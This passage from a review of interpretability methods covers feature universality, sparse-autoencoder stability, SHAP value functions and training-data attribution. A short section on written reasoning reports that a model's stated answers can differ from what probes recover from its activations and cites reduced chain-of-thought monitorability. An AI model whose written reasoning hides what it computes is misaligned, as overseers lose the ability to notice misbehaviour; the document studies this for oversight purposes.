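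The true gap may be larger than 0.02, though, because the best match tends to improve with more candidates. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and half as many in the retrained Pythia.

A bigger concern is that the features with correlations close to 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Pairs of more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. The two models also had the same training data and divided text into tokens in the same way, so they may both have a feature for commas simply because the text is full of commas.

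### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a reason to take this concern seriously. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to judge which of the marked tokens had activated the feature. In many settings the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider on the smallest models.

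A random network has learned nothing, so a good label for one of its features can't describe a learned computation. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since any particular concept is rare, and that random layers preserve or even amplify this sparsity. Their experiments with artificial data give some support to both preservation and amplification but don't show which matters more in transformers.

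Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score for labels doesn't show that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned, so researchers should routinely run the same analysis on a random network. They do not conclude that autoencoders are useless. In trained models, features in deeper layers were less tied to single tokens, while features in random networks stayed simple in every layer. Other researchers had also found clear differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in models of chess.

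Wang and colleagues' baselines were neurons and retrained models. If the features of a randomly initialised Mamba matched Pythia's nearly as well, most of the 0.74 would reflect the text rather than what the models had learned. A random network is less likely to produce the moderate correlations between complex features than the near-perfect ones between simple features, so the moderate ones may be better evidence for universality.

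### Features that change with the seed

Another difficulty is that two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). By this test, two autoencoders for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with four times as many features, shared 30%.

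The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another run responded to characters embedded in longer words.

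This result is not directly comparable to Wang and colleagues' 0.81 for the same size of Pythia model, despite the apparent conflict. Wang and colleagues averaged correlations between patterns of activity, while Paulo and Belrose applied a threshold to the similarity of directions. Wang and colleagues also used an older type of autoencoder, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than the newer type in their main experiments.

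Dictionary size also affects which features an autoencoder learns. A feature in a small dictionary may split into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, and Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoder features are therefore not the model's basic units. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds, while longer training increased the overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can perform well without learning reproducible features.

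The most detailed reply is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

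Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs lie in roughly the same region of the activation space. On this account, the region is a real property of the model, but the directions an autoencoder learns within it are partly arbitrary, so two runs can cover the same region without sharing any directions.

That is a good reason to think the unstable features aren't noise. It doesn't show that a model has a complete and unique list of features, and Paulo and Belrose had already recommended treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations. The 75% figure may also be too high for large models, since the main experiment used a small model and a dictionary of 16,384 features.

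Wang and colleagues found that simple features matched best, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues found that simple features, at least those for fragments and punctuation, were often the unstable ones. This tension is unresolved. The choice of measure may explain part of it, because two features that respond to the same punctuation mark have correlated activity even if they point in different directions.

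Some researchers build dictionaries meant to be shared. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs and built a new autoencoder from the most reproducible ones, with little or no loss in reconstruction accuracy. Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learn one dictionary from several layers or models at once, so features don't have to be matched afterwards. But a shared dictionary can still contain many features that come from the text, so it needs the same comparison with a random network.

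### Components that only some models have

A mixture-of-experts model has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Ordinary transformers have no experts, so findings about experts can't carry over to them directly.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that short descriptions can capture what individual experts do, which would make experts a convenient unit of analysis between single neurons and dictionaries that take a lot of compute. It also suggests that models become easier to understand as routers use a smaller share of the experts. The study didn't include the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and it doesn't claim that each expert has only one role. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) connects experts to autoencoder features. In a dictionary of about a million features, more than half of those in every layer had exactly one dominant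 expert.

The two results are consistent with each other, but they too should be compared with a random baseline. A router with random parameters would still tend to send identical tokens to the same experts, so those experts might look specialised before any training.

### How far universality goes

The case for universality is strongest for algorithms and for where computations happen, as with repeated patterns and the recall of facts. It is weaker for individual features, which may change with the random seed even within a single model, and weakest for claims about specific named components. Even in the stronger cases, different networks may be similar either because few other solutions work or because they were trained on the same text.

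If the next model is trained on similar text, a developer can reasonably use old findings to decide where to look first, then repeat the patching to check, whatever the explanation. The explanation matters more for claims that a finding applies to neural networks in general. The comparisons with recurrent networks all date from 2024 and used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about much larger models or other designs.

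### Written reasoning

Anyone can read a chain of thought in any model that writes one, without adapting the method to the architecture. But its reliability depends on training and can change even when the architecture doesn't. In the "Bob" experiment, training changed the answers a model gave while probes could still recover the correct ones from its activations, so a model's text can differ from the information inside it. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model reports reduced monitorability, which means people can rely less on the model's written reasoning to notice misbehaviour. A developer who has found written reasoning trustworthy in one model therefore has to test it again in the next.

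## Explaining the model or explaining the data: what happens when a feature is removed

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP are model-agnostic, so they don't have to find matching parts in a new architecture. All four hide some features of the input, replace them with something else, run the model, and summarise how the output changed. Occlusion hides one region at a time, while RISE and LIME hide random combinations. RISE scores a region by the average output over the runs in which it stayed visible. LIME fits a linear formula and scores a region by its weight in that formula. SHAP averages the effect of revealing a feature over different sets of already visible features. All these scores depend on what replaces the hidden features.

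### Filling a gap in an image

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so software can't leave a hole in a photograph. Most people paint the hidden region black or another neutral colour. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects the network. They removed squares of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 photographs. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the squares black. For ViT-S, an image transformer of similar size, they left out the corresponding tokens. This is possible because the attention layers of a plain image transformer accept any number of tokens, and the remaining tokens still encode their positions in the picture.

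When Jain and colleagues blacked out half the squares in each photograph, ResNet-50 labelled many of the photographs as mazes, crossword puzzles or cartons, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant squares first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, most of its new labels had little to do with the old ones. They call this distortion missingness bias. ViT-S usually kept its original label or changed to a related one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

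Missingness bias also affects LIME. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50, filling the removed regions with eight colours in turn, and the highest-scoring regions for any two colours agreed little more than randomly chosen regions would. LIME's explanation for ViT-S was the same every time, but only because removing tokens requires no fill colour.

The deletion test is more informative. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest should change a prediction faster than removing random regions. On ViT-S it did, and explanations computed for the model scored better than those computed for a copy trained from another random seed. On ResNet-50, removing LIME's regions changed the predictions about as fast as removing random ones. This doesn't prove that LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 were bad, because this test also painted squares black and may have been unable to detect a good explanation.

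Leaving out tokens accounts for only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares for ViT-S, as they had for ResNet-50, ViT-S showed more bias than when they left out the tokens, but still much less than ResNet-50.

In convolutional networks, filling the hidden region with average or random colours caused about as much bias as filling it with black. Blurring the region reduced the bias, but people could often still roughly make out the object in a fully blurred photograph, so the network might too. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the squares missing largely solved the problem, and LIME's explanations then beat random ones. But retraining produces a different network, and its explanations may not hold for the original.

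Leaving out tokens doesn't work on every transformer. Swin merges neighbouring tokens during processing, so it needs a complete grid, much as a convolutional network does. Leaving out tokens also doesn't suit methods that dim a region gradually, because a token is either present or absent. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows a few more examples of masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies and image transformers classify correctly, but they add little to the earlier measurements.

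### Shapley values

A loan model usually has no tokens to leave out, and it needs a number for income. To remove income, SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) substitutes values from other people's applications and averages the model's predictions over many of them.

SHAP takes its scoring rule from a 1953 result by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's earnings among its members. The features are the team, and the model's output is what they earn. The rule needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the score of feature i is

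φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when someone who knows S also learns feature i. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore feature i's average contribution over all the orders in which someone could learn the features.

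Shapley values have four properties, and no other scores have all of them.

- The scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output when nothing is known.
- Two features that always contribute equally get equal scores.
- A feature that never changes v gets zero.
- If v is the sum of two value functions, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Computing the scores exactly requires evaluating v for 2ⁿ sets, or about a billion for 30 features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee called Kernel SHAP. It samples some of the sets and fits a linear formula to the results, as LIME does, but with different weights. With ten features, a set containing one feature has a weight of 0.1, while a set containing five has a weight of about 0.0014, so the fit depends mostly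 on sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. Fitting the formula to all the sets with these weights gives the exact Shapley values.

LIME and SHAP also explain different quantities. In an example from Aas and colleagues, a model predicts the probability that a driver will crash. The Shapley values explain why this probability differs from the average for all licence holders, while LIME's scores explain how it differs from the average for similar drivers.

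### Two value functions

Using the formula requires defining v, which means deciding what the model's output is when some features are unknown. Let x be the input being explained and X an input drawn at random from the data.

The interventional value function draws the unknown features regardless of the known ones:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

The observational value function draws them only from cases that match the known ones:

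v(S) = average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S

Suppose the only known feature is an income of 20,000. The interventional version combines this income with the debts and credit histories of randomly chosen applicants, including very rich ones. The observational version uses only the debts and credit histories of people who earn about 20,000. Some authors call the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the observational version "conditional" or "on-manifold". The two versions are identical when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

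### A feature the model never reads

A small example shows how far the two can differ. The model f = 2·x₁ ignores its second input, x₂. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0, and their correlation is 0.8. We want to explain the model's output of 2 for the input (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
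| x₂ only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The value functions differ only in the third row. Among cases with x₂ = 1, the average of x₁ is 0.8, so the average output is 1.6. The interventional version averages over all values of x₁ regardless of x₂, which gives 0.

With two features there are two orderings, and each score is the average of two contributions. The interventional scores are

x₁: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 0) = 2

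x₂: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0

The observational scores are

x₁: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 1.6) = 1.2

x₂: ½ × (1.6 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0.8

Both pairs of scores add up to 2, but the observational version assigns 40% of the total to a feature that the model never uses. For this input, the score of x₂ equals the correlation between the features, so it would be 0 if they were independent and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. The same problem applies to the bank whose model ignored postcode, because postcode and income were correlated in its records.

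### The case for the interventional choice

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational value function. Because that function was hard to compute, their software assumed that the features were independent, which amounts to using the interventional one. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the definition was wrong and that SHAP should use the interventional function, as the software already did. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the observational function more accurately.

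They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the program. Income and postcode are related in the world, perhaps because one influences the other, but anyone can type in a new postcode and leave the income as it was. To find out what the program does with the postcode, we should change that entry and let the others vary as they normally do. In causal terms, this is an intervention on the program's inputs. The interventional value function measures its average effect, and we can use it without knowing what causes what outside the computer.

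The main objection to the observational choice is that it gives credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to be explained, it received observational credit and the other features' scores shrank. An analyst can change this kind of explanation by adding a column to the table, without changing the model.

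*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that observational scores are also hard to estimate. The simplest approach averages the model's output over rows of the training data that match the known features. But if every value in the row being explained is unique, whichever feature becomes known first singles out that row and gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all get the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset of 442 diabetes patients would be enough to cause this. Accepting approximate matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

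The supporting experiments by Janzing and colleagues are weaker than their argument. The researchers used linear models, took each feature's weight times its distance from the average as the correct score, and found that the interventional version came closer to it. But for a linear model, that product is the interventional score, so the observational version could not have come closer.

### The case for staying close to real data

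Aas and colleagues think v should instead be our best guess at the model's output when we know only some of the features. In the example, if we know only that x₂ = 1, we should guess 1.6, because that guess has the smallest average squared error. Guessing 0 ignores useful information. On this view, assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They measure accuracy by distance from "the true Shapley values", which they define observationally, so neither side can persuade the other with accuracy tests.

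Proponents of the observational choice also object that the interventional choice runs the model on impossible inputs. For example, it might combine one applicant's age of 20 with another's 30 years of credit history. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that such inputs lie outside the training data, so the model's outputs for them may be meaningless.

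Frye and colleagues' best evidence is an artificial dataset of 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, all the features are close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In one case out of a hundred, the first five features are close to one value and the rest are close to the other. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. Because the first five features are what make a case an outlier, Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless it gave those five the highest scores. Interventional explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two-thirds when there was more. Observational explanations were wrong far less often.

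The interventional version fails here because it combines values from different cases, which creates new outliers with the kind of mismatched features the model is meant to detect. The gap may overstate the observational version's advantage, however, since Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data and didn't have to estimate it.

Janzing and colleagues' argument can be used to defend testing a model on unrealistic inputs, since a program accepts any combination of inputs and what it does with them is a fact about the program. This defence works well for 2·x₁, which treats x₁ the same way whatever x₂ is. It is less convincing for a neural network, whose behaviour on unrealistic inputs may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

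Frye and colleagues also see an advantage in giving credit to unused features. They trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the input for sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The two networks had similar observational scores. A company could use this adjustment to make a biased model look neutral.

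But the interventional score of zero is accurate if the question is whether the adjusted network uses the input for sex. The network presumably gets much the same information from other inputs, such as occupation or marital status. An observational score can show that this information is available, but it doesn't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is only correlated with something it uses. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of the opposite fairness problem, that someone who sees observational credit for a protected characteristic may wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

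The underlying disagreement is about when two models are the same. Suppose x₁ and x₂ were always equal in the data. The models 2·x₁ and 2·x₂ would then agree on every real case. For the input (1, 1), both models would have observational scores of 1 and 1, but the interventional scores would be 2 and 0 for 2·x₁, and 0 and 2 for 2·x₂. Frye and colleagues think models that behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. That is reasonable if the data will stay as they are, but if the two features might later differ, a user needs to know which one the model uses.

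### Why the uniqueness theorem doesn't decide the matter

People often defend SHAP by citing the theorem that only Shapley values have the four properties. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the theorem takes the value function v as given. Each value function has one set of scores with the four properties, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one value function to another.

The Shapley property that gives a score of zero to features that never change v can be mistaken for a guarantee that features the model doesn't use get zero. In the example, the model doesn't use x₂, but learning x₂ raises the observational v from 0 to 1.6, so x₂ can have a score of 0.8 without violating the property. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same in practice. Their linear model of diabetes used only three of its ten features, and the observational method gave credit to all ten.

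"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" argues for Baseline Shapley, which takes the values of removed features from a single baseline. Averaging its scores over baselines drawn at random from the data gives the interventional scores. A single baseline is useful because it can be chosen to suit the purpose of the explanation. For a refused applicant, the baseline could use the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

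Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method with one list of properties that apply to the model itself, and that Integrated Gradients is the only method with a slightly different list. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, an input of (5, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives scores of 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. The list for Baseline Shapley requires that a feature's score never fall when its value rises, if the function never falls as that feature rises. The list for Integrated Gradients requires that scores be proportional to the features' values whenever the function depends only on their sum. Both requirements sound sensible, so a uniqueness theorem supports a method only as far as there is reason to prefer its list of properties.

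### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, argue that neither value function is right in general. Interventional scores are "true to the model", because they reflect what the model does with its inputs. Observational scores are "true to the data", because they also reflect how the features are related. ("The data" here means the relationships between features, and not the influence of particular training examples.)

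An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports this description of observational scores. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They then trained 1,024 more forests, one for every combination of the ten features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the original forest's observational scores. Frye and colleagues also show mathematically that, as a model approaches perfect accuracy, its observational scores come to depend only on the data.

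Chen and colleagues illustrate their argument with two experiments. The first used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time in rank order. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

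This result is unsurprising because, as Chen and colleagues more or less explain, a feature's interventional score in a linear model is exactly how much the model's output changes when that feature is set to its average. The experiment does show how observational scores can mislead an applicant. They give some of the credit to features the model doesn't use, and changing those features has no effect on the model's output. It is less clear that the interventional ranking would help a real applicant, because people can't change their age, and someone who takes a better job changes several features at once.

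The second experiment concerns acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Biologists want to know which genes determine how patients respond to a drug, and the model is only a means of finding them. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes, picked 40 genes at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of their activity levels plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model designed to use few features, and ranked the genes by their average Shapley values. At every position in the list, the observational ranking contained more of the 40 true genes than the interventional ranking, and both did better than a random order.

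The observational ranking did better because Lasso tends to keep only one of several genes that are active together, and it may drop the true one. Dropped genes get an interventional score of zero, whereas observational scores spread the credit across all the correlated genes.

But the biologists could get the same benefit by changing the model. Elastic Net is a linear model like the Lasso, but it spreads its weights over correlated features. Interventional scores for an Elastic Net recovered about as many true genes as observational scores for the Lasso. The observational calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and training the Elastic Net took seconds. Both experiments used linear models, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether either approach would work for more complicated models, and which would work better.

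They think explanations should be true to the model in most uses of explainable AI, because people usually want to know about the model. They also suggest avoiding the choice by redesigning the inputs to be independent, which would make the two value functions agree. However, the new inputs might mean less to a loan applicant than income and debt do.

### Using knowledge about causes

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues propose a third value function. Like Janzing and colleagues, they set the known features by intervention, but they imagine intervening in the world instead of on the program's inputs, so changing a feature also changes whatever it causes.

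One example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. For two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter, the interventional explanations are identical because the model receives the same temperature. But 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The causal scores reflect this difference because the season affects the temperature, which affects the prediction.

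The causal scores for f = 2·x₁ depend on why x₁ and x₂ are correlated.

| Why the features are correlated | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 2 | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| x₂ causes x₁, and causes always come first in the ordering | 0.4 | 1.6 |

If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises x₁ to 0.8 on average, so x₂ affects the output indirectly. If x₁ causes x₂, or if something else causes both, changing x₂ does not change x₁, and x₂ gets no credit. The last row uses only the ordering in which x₂ comes first, so x₂ gets the full indirect effect of 1.6. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the last two rows may depend on context, since people sometimes blame the root cause and sometimes spread the blame.

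The same data fit all of these rows, so a user must already know the causes or assume them. The method can work with partial knowledge, such as knowing that age comes before income, but a wrong assumption could produce wrong scores without warning.

Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. When x₂ causes x₁, the 0.8 for x₂ is entirely indirect and the 1.2 for x₁ is entirely direct. They note that observational scores can be split in a similar way. Splitting the scores answers much of the objection about unused features, because a reader can see that the model doesn't use x₂ itself.

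### Explanations without running the model

All the methods so far need to run the model on new inputs, which companies don't always allow. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) try to avoid this in *ExplainerPFN*, with a method that needs only a table of inputs and the model's prediction for each row.

ExplainerPFN is a transformer trained on artificial tables, each generated from a random causal network. A small neural network was trained on each table, and its SHAP values were computed. ExplainerPFN learned to predict these values from the inputs and predictions alone. For a new table, it returns the most likely SHAP values based on the artificial tables it has seen.

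Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 public datasets by comparing its scores with the SHAP values of a random forest. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. A comparison method that received ten of the forest's actual SHAP explanations did better on seven of the 11 datasets, so even very limited access to a model can produce better scores than no access. ExplainerPFN also tended to get worse as the number of features grew, and it often ranked the features correctly but got the relative sizes of their scores wrong.

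Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge a more basic limit. A method that uses only inputs and predictions cannot distinguish between models that make the same predictions, but those models can have different Shapley values, as 2·x₁ and 2·x₂ do when the two features are always equal. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore describe their scores as true to the data. That description is a little awkward, because they trained and tested ExplainerPFN on the SHAP values of particular models, and SHAP software commonly uses the interventional value function.

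Fonseca and Stoyanovich suggest using the method to audit proprietary models, for example to check whether they use race or gender. The method could help an auditor decide what to investigate, but it would be poor evidence of what a model uses. A company that wanted to hide its model's use of a protected characteristic could correctly say that another model with the same predictions might ignore that characteristic.

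### What an auditor and a scientist should ask for

An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses postcode should ask for interventional scores and permission to run the model. The auditor should also ask which applicants' data replaced the values of removed features. The bank should choose this reference group before it sees the scores, since the choice can change the reasons given for a refusal. The auditor can check the scores by repeating the calculation with reference applicants who resemble the refused one. If the main reasons change, the original scores may have depended on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

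A score of zero for postcode doesn't show that the model treats neighbourhoods equally, because other inputs may stand in for postcode. An auditor can check how well those inputs predict postcode and compare refusal rates between neighbourhoods. Observational scores can also help, preferably split into direct and indirect parts, but the bank shouldn't give them to applicants as reasons for a refusal.

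An auditor of an image classifier should ask what replaced the hidden regions. If the classifier is a convolutional network, the bank or hospital using it should repeat the explanation with several different fills for those regions. If it is a plain image transformer, the bank or hospital can leave out the regions' tokens instead.

A scientist looking for genes should use scores that share credit among correlated features, either observational scores or interventional scores for a model that spreads its weights. With observational scores, the scientist also needs to know how the software estimated the relationships between features and which columns it included, since both affect the results. If biologists already know which genes regulate which, causal Shapley values can use that knowledge. Otherwise, a high score may belong to a gene that drives the response or to one that is active at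 the same time, and the scientist has to change the gene's activity in the laboratory to find out which.

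## Attributing an output to features, training examples or components

"Explaining the data" can mean computing scores that are "true to the data". It can also mean describing a dataset, which doesn't require a model, or finding the training examples that influenced a model's output.

### Describing a dataset

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced AI Explainability 360, an open-source IBM toolkit with a decision tree for choosing a method. Users first decide whether they want a static explanation or an interactive one. Those who want a static one then choose between understanding the data and understanding the model.

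One method for explaining data, ProtoDash, picks a small set of varied, representative examples and gives each a weight. A bank could use it to reduce 100,000 loan records to 50 typical borrowers before deciding what kind of model to build. From that list, the bank might notice that the records contain hardly any young borrowers. The list would not depend on which model the bank chose. Of the nine toolkits that Arya and colleagues compared, only IBM's offered explanations of data. A follow-up paper, *AI Explainability 360* (2021), still describes the toolkit as a way to explain both models and data.

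ProtoDash can also explain a single case. If a model recommends approving Alice's loan, a loan officer can use it to find similar applicants whose loans were approved. Arya and colleagues put this use on the model side of the tree, in the same category as methods that find influential training examples. But a search for similar borrowers doesn't measure influence. It can use the records alone, without any information about how the model learned. Some of the borrowers it finds may have had no effect on the model's output for Alice, and a borrower quite unlike her may have had a large one.

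### Leaving out one training example

The most direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training data, the numbers 1, 2 and 9. It predicts 4. Without the 9 it would predict 1.5, so the 9 contributed 2.5. The same calculation gives −1.5 for the 1 and −1 for the 2. These contributions add up to 0, not 4, so unlike relevance scores they aren't shares of the output.

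This leave-one-out method needs a new model for every training example, or 50,000 models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same data differ. That difference can hide the effect of one missing example.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions replace removal with a very small change. Give each training example a weight wᵢ, where 1 means normal use and 0 means removal, and let f(w) be the output of a model trained with those weights. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the approximation as

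f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ) × (wᵢ − 1)

with the derivatives taken at the normal weights. The estimated contribution of example i is therefore ∂f/∂wᵢ. For the 9 in the example, this is (9 − 4)/3, or about 1.67, well below the true 2.5. The estimate is poor because removing the 9 removes a third of the data. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate and the true contribution would differ by only 0.1%.

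The derivative has a simple formula if the training loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, and training reaches the bottom:

∂f/∂wᵢ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

θ is the trained parameters, ∇φ is the gradient of the output with respect to them, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the total training loss. If the loss for each number is ½(θ − xᵢ)², then ∇φ is 1, H is 3 and ∇ℓᵢ for the 9 is −5. The result is again 1.67.

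Deep networks don't have convex losses, and training often stops before it reaches any minimum. For a network with 10 million parameters, H would also have 100 trillion entries, so software has to approximate it. EK-FAC is a widely used method.

TracIn follows the training run instead. A training step on example j with step size η moves the parameters by −η∇ℓⱼ, which lowers the loss on a test case by roughly η∇ℓⱼ · ∇ℓ_test. TracIn adds up these products:

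score of example j = Σₜ ηₜ × ∇ℓⱼ(θₜ) · ∇ℓ_test(θₜ)

This assumes that steps are small and that their effects add up. An example gets no credit for changing what the model learns from later examples.

Datamodels apply the idea behind LIME to training data. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output. They then fit a linear formula with one input per training example, set to 1 if the subset contained the example and 0 if it didn't. Each example's weight in the formula is its score. This method doesn't assume convexity, but it does assume that the effects of examples add up, and it requires a great deal of retraining. TRAK estimates similar scores from a few trained models. It compresses each example's gradient and treats the network as a linear model of those gradients, which makes the problem convex. Its scores are accurate only to the extent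 that the network behaves like that linear model.

Ilyas and Engstrom compute ∂f/∂wᵢ exactly, without assuming convexity. Their method, MAGIC, starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters and works backwards through the training run. At each step, it calculates how the weights of the examples used there affected the output, then passes the gradient back to the previous step. Predictions based on the exact derivative are still approximate, because f isn't linear in the weights.

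### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output for a test case.
3. Predict each of those outputs by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, then average over test cases.

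A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with older methods. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) later calculated the same exact derivatives on similar models. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) tested EK-FAC.

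| Model | Method | Data removed | Retrained with | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, photographs (Ilyas and Engstrom) | MAGIC | 1% | Same random seed | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9, photographs (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Older methods | 1% | Same random seed | 0.25 |
| ResNet-9, photographs (Chen and colleagues) | Exact derivatives | 1% | Same random seed | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9, photographs (Chen and colleagues) | Exact derivatives | 5% | Same random seed | 0.78 |
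| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | Exact derivatives | 5% | Same random seed | Over 0.99 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuning (Vary and colleagues) | EK-FAC, ten models | 50% | Five random seeds | 0.46 |

The exact derivatives do extremely well when little training data is removed, but worse on ResNet-9 when more is removed. *Bergson* (2026) introduces a software library for these methods and uses 400 retrainings of GPT-2 to score MAGIC and EK-FAC, with results comparable to the published ones.

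The contrast between 0.96 and 0.25 overstates the weakness of the older methods, though. They predict how the average model would respond to a change in the data, but Ilyas and Engstrom tested them on a single training run with its random choices held fixed. Predictions about the average model are useful for choosing the next model's training data, while a developer investigating a deployed model needs predictions about that specific model.

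When methods are tested against the average, random variation between retrained models lowers the LDS. Vary and colleagues show that, for an ordinary correlation, the score measured with R random seeds is the true score divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of random variation to variation caused by the data. They estimate λ at 3.43 for ResNet-9, so with one retraining per subset even a perfect method could score only about 0.48. For GPT-2, λ is 0.39 and a perfect method could reach about 0.96 with five seeds, so randomness explains very little of EK-FAC's shortfall there.

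Computation is the main obstacle to using exact derivatives. For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce this by measuring combinations of outputs, but accuracy falls sharply. With 100 backward passes for 500 outputs and 1% of the data removed, their approximation scored 0.45 on ResNet-9 and 0.55 on the language model.

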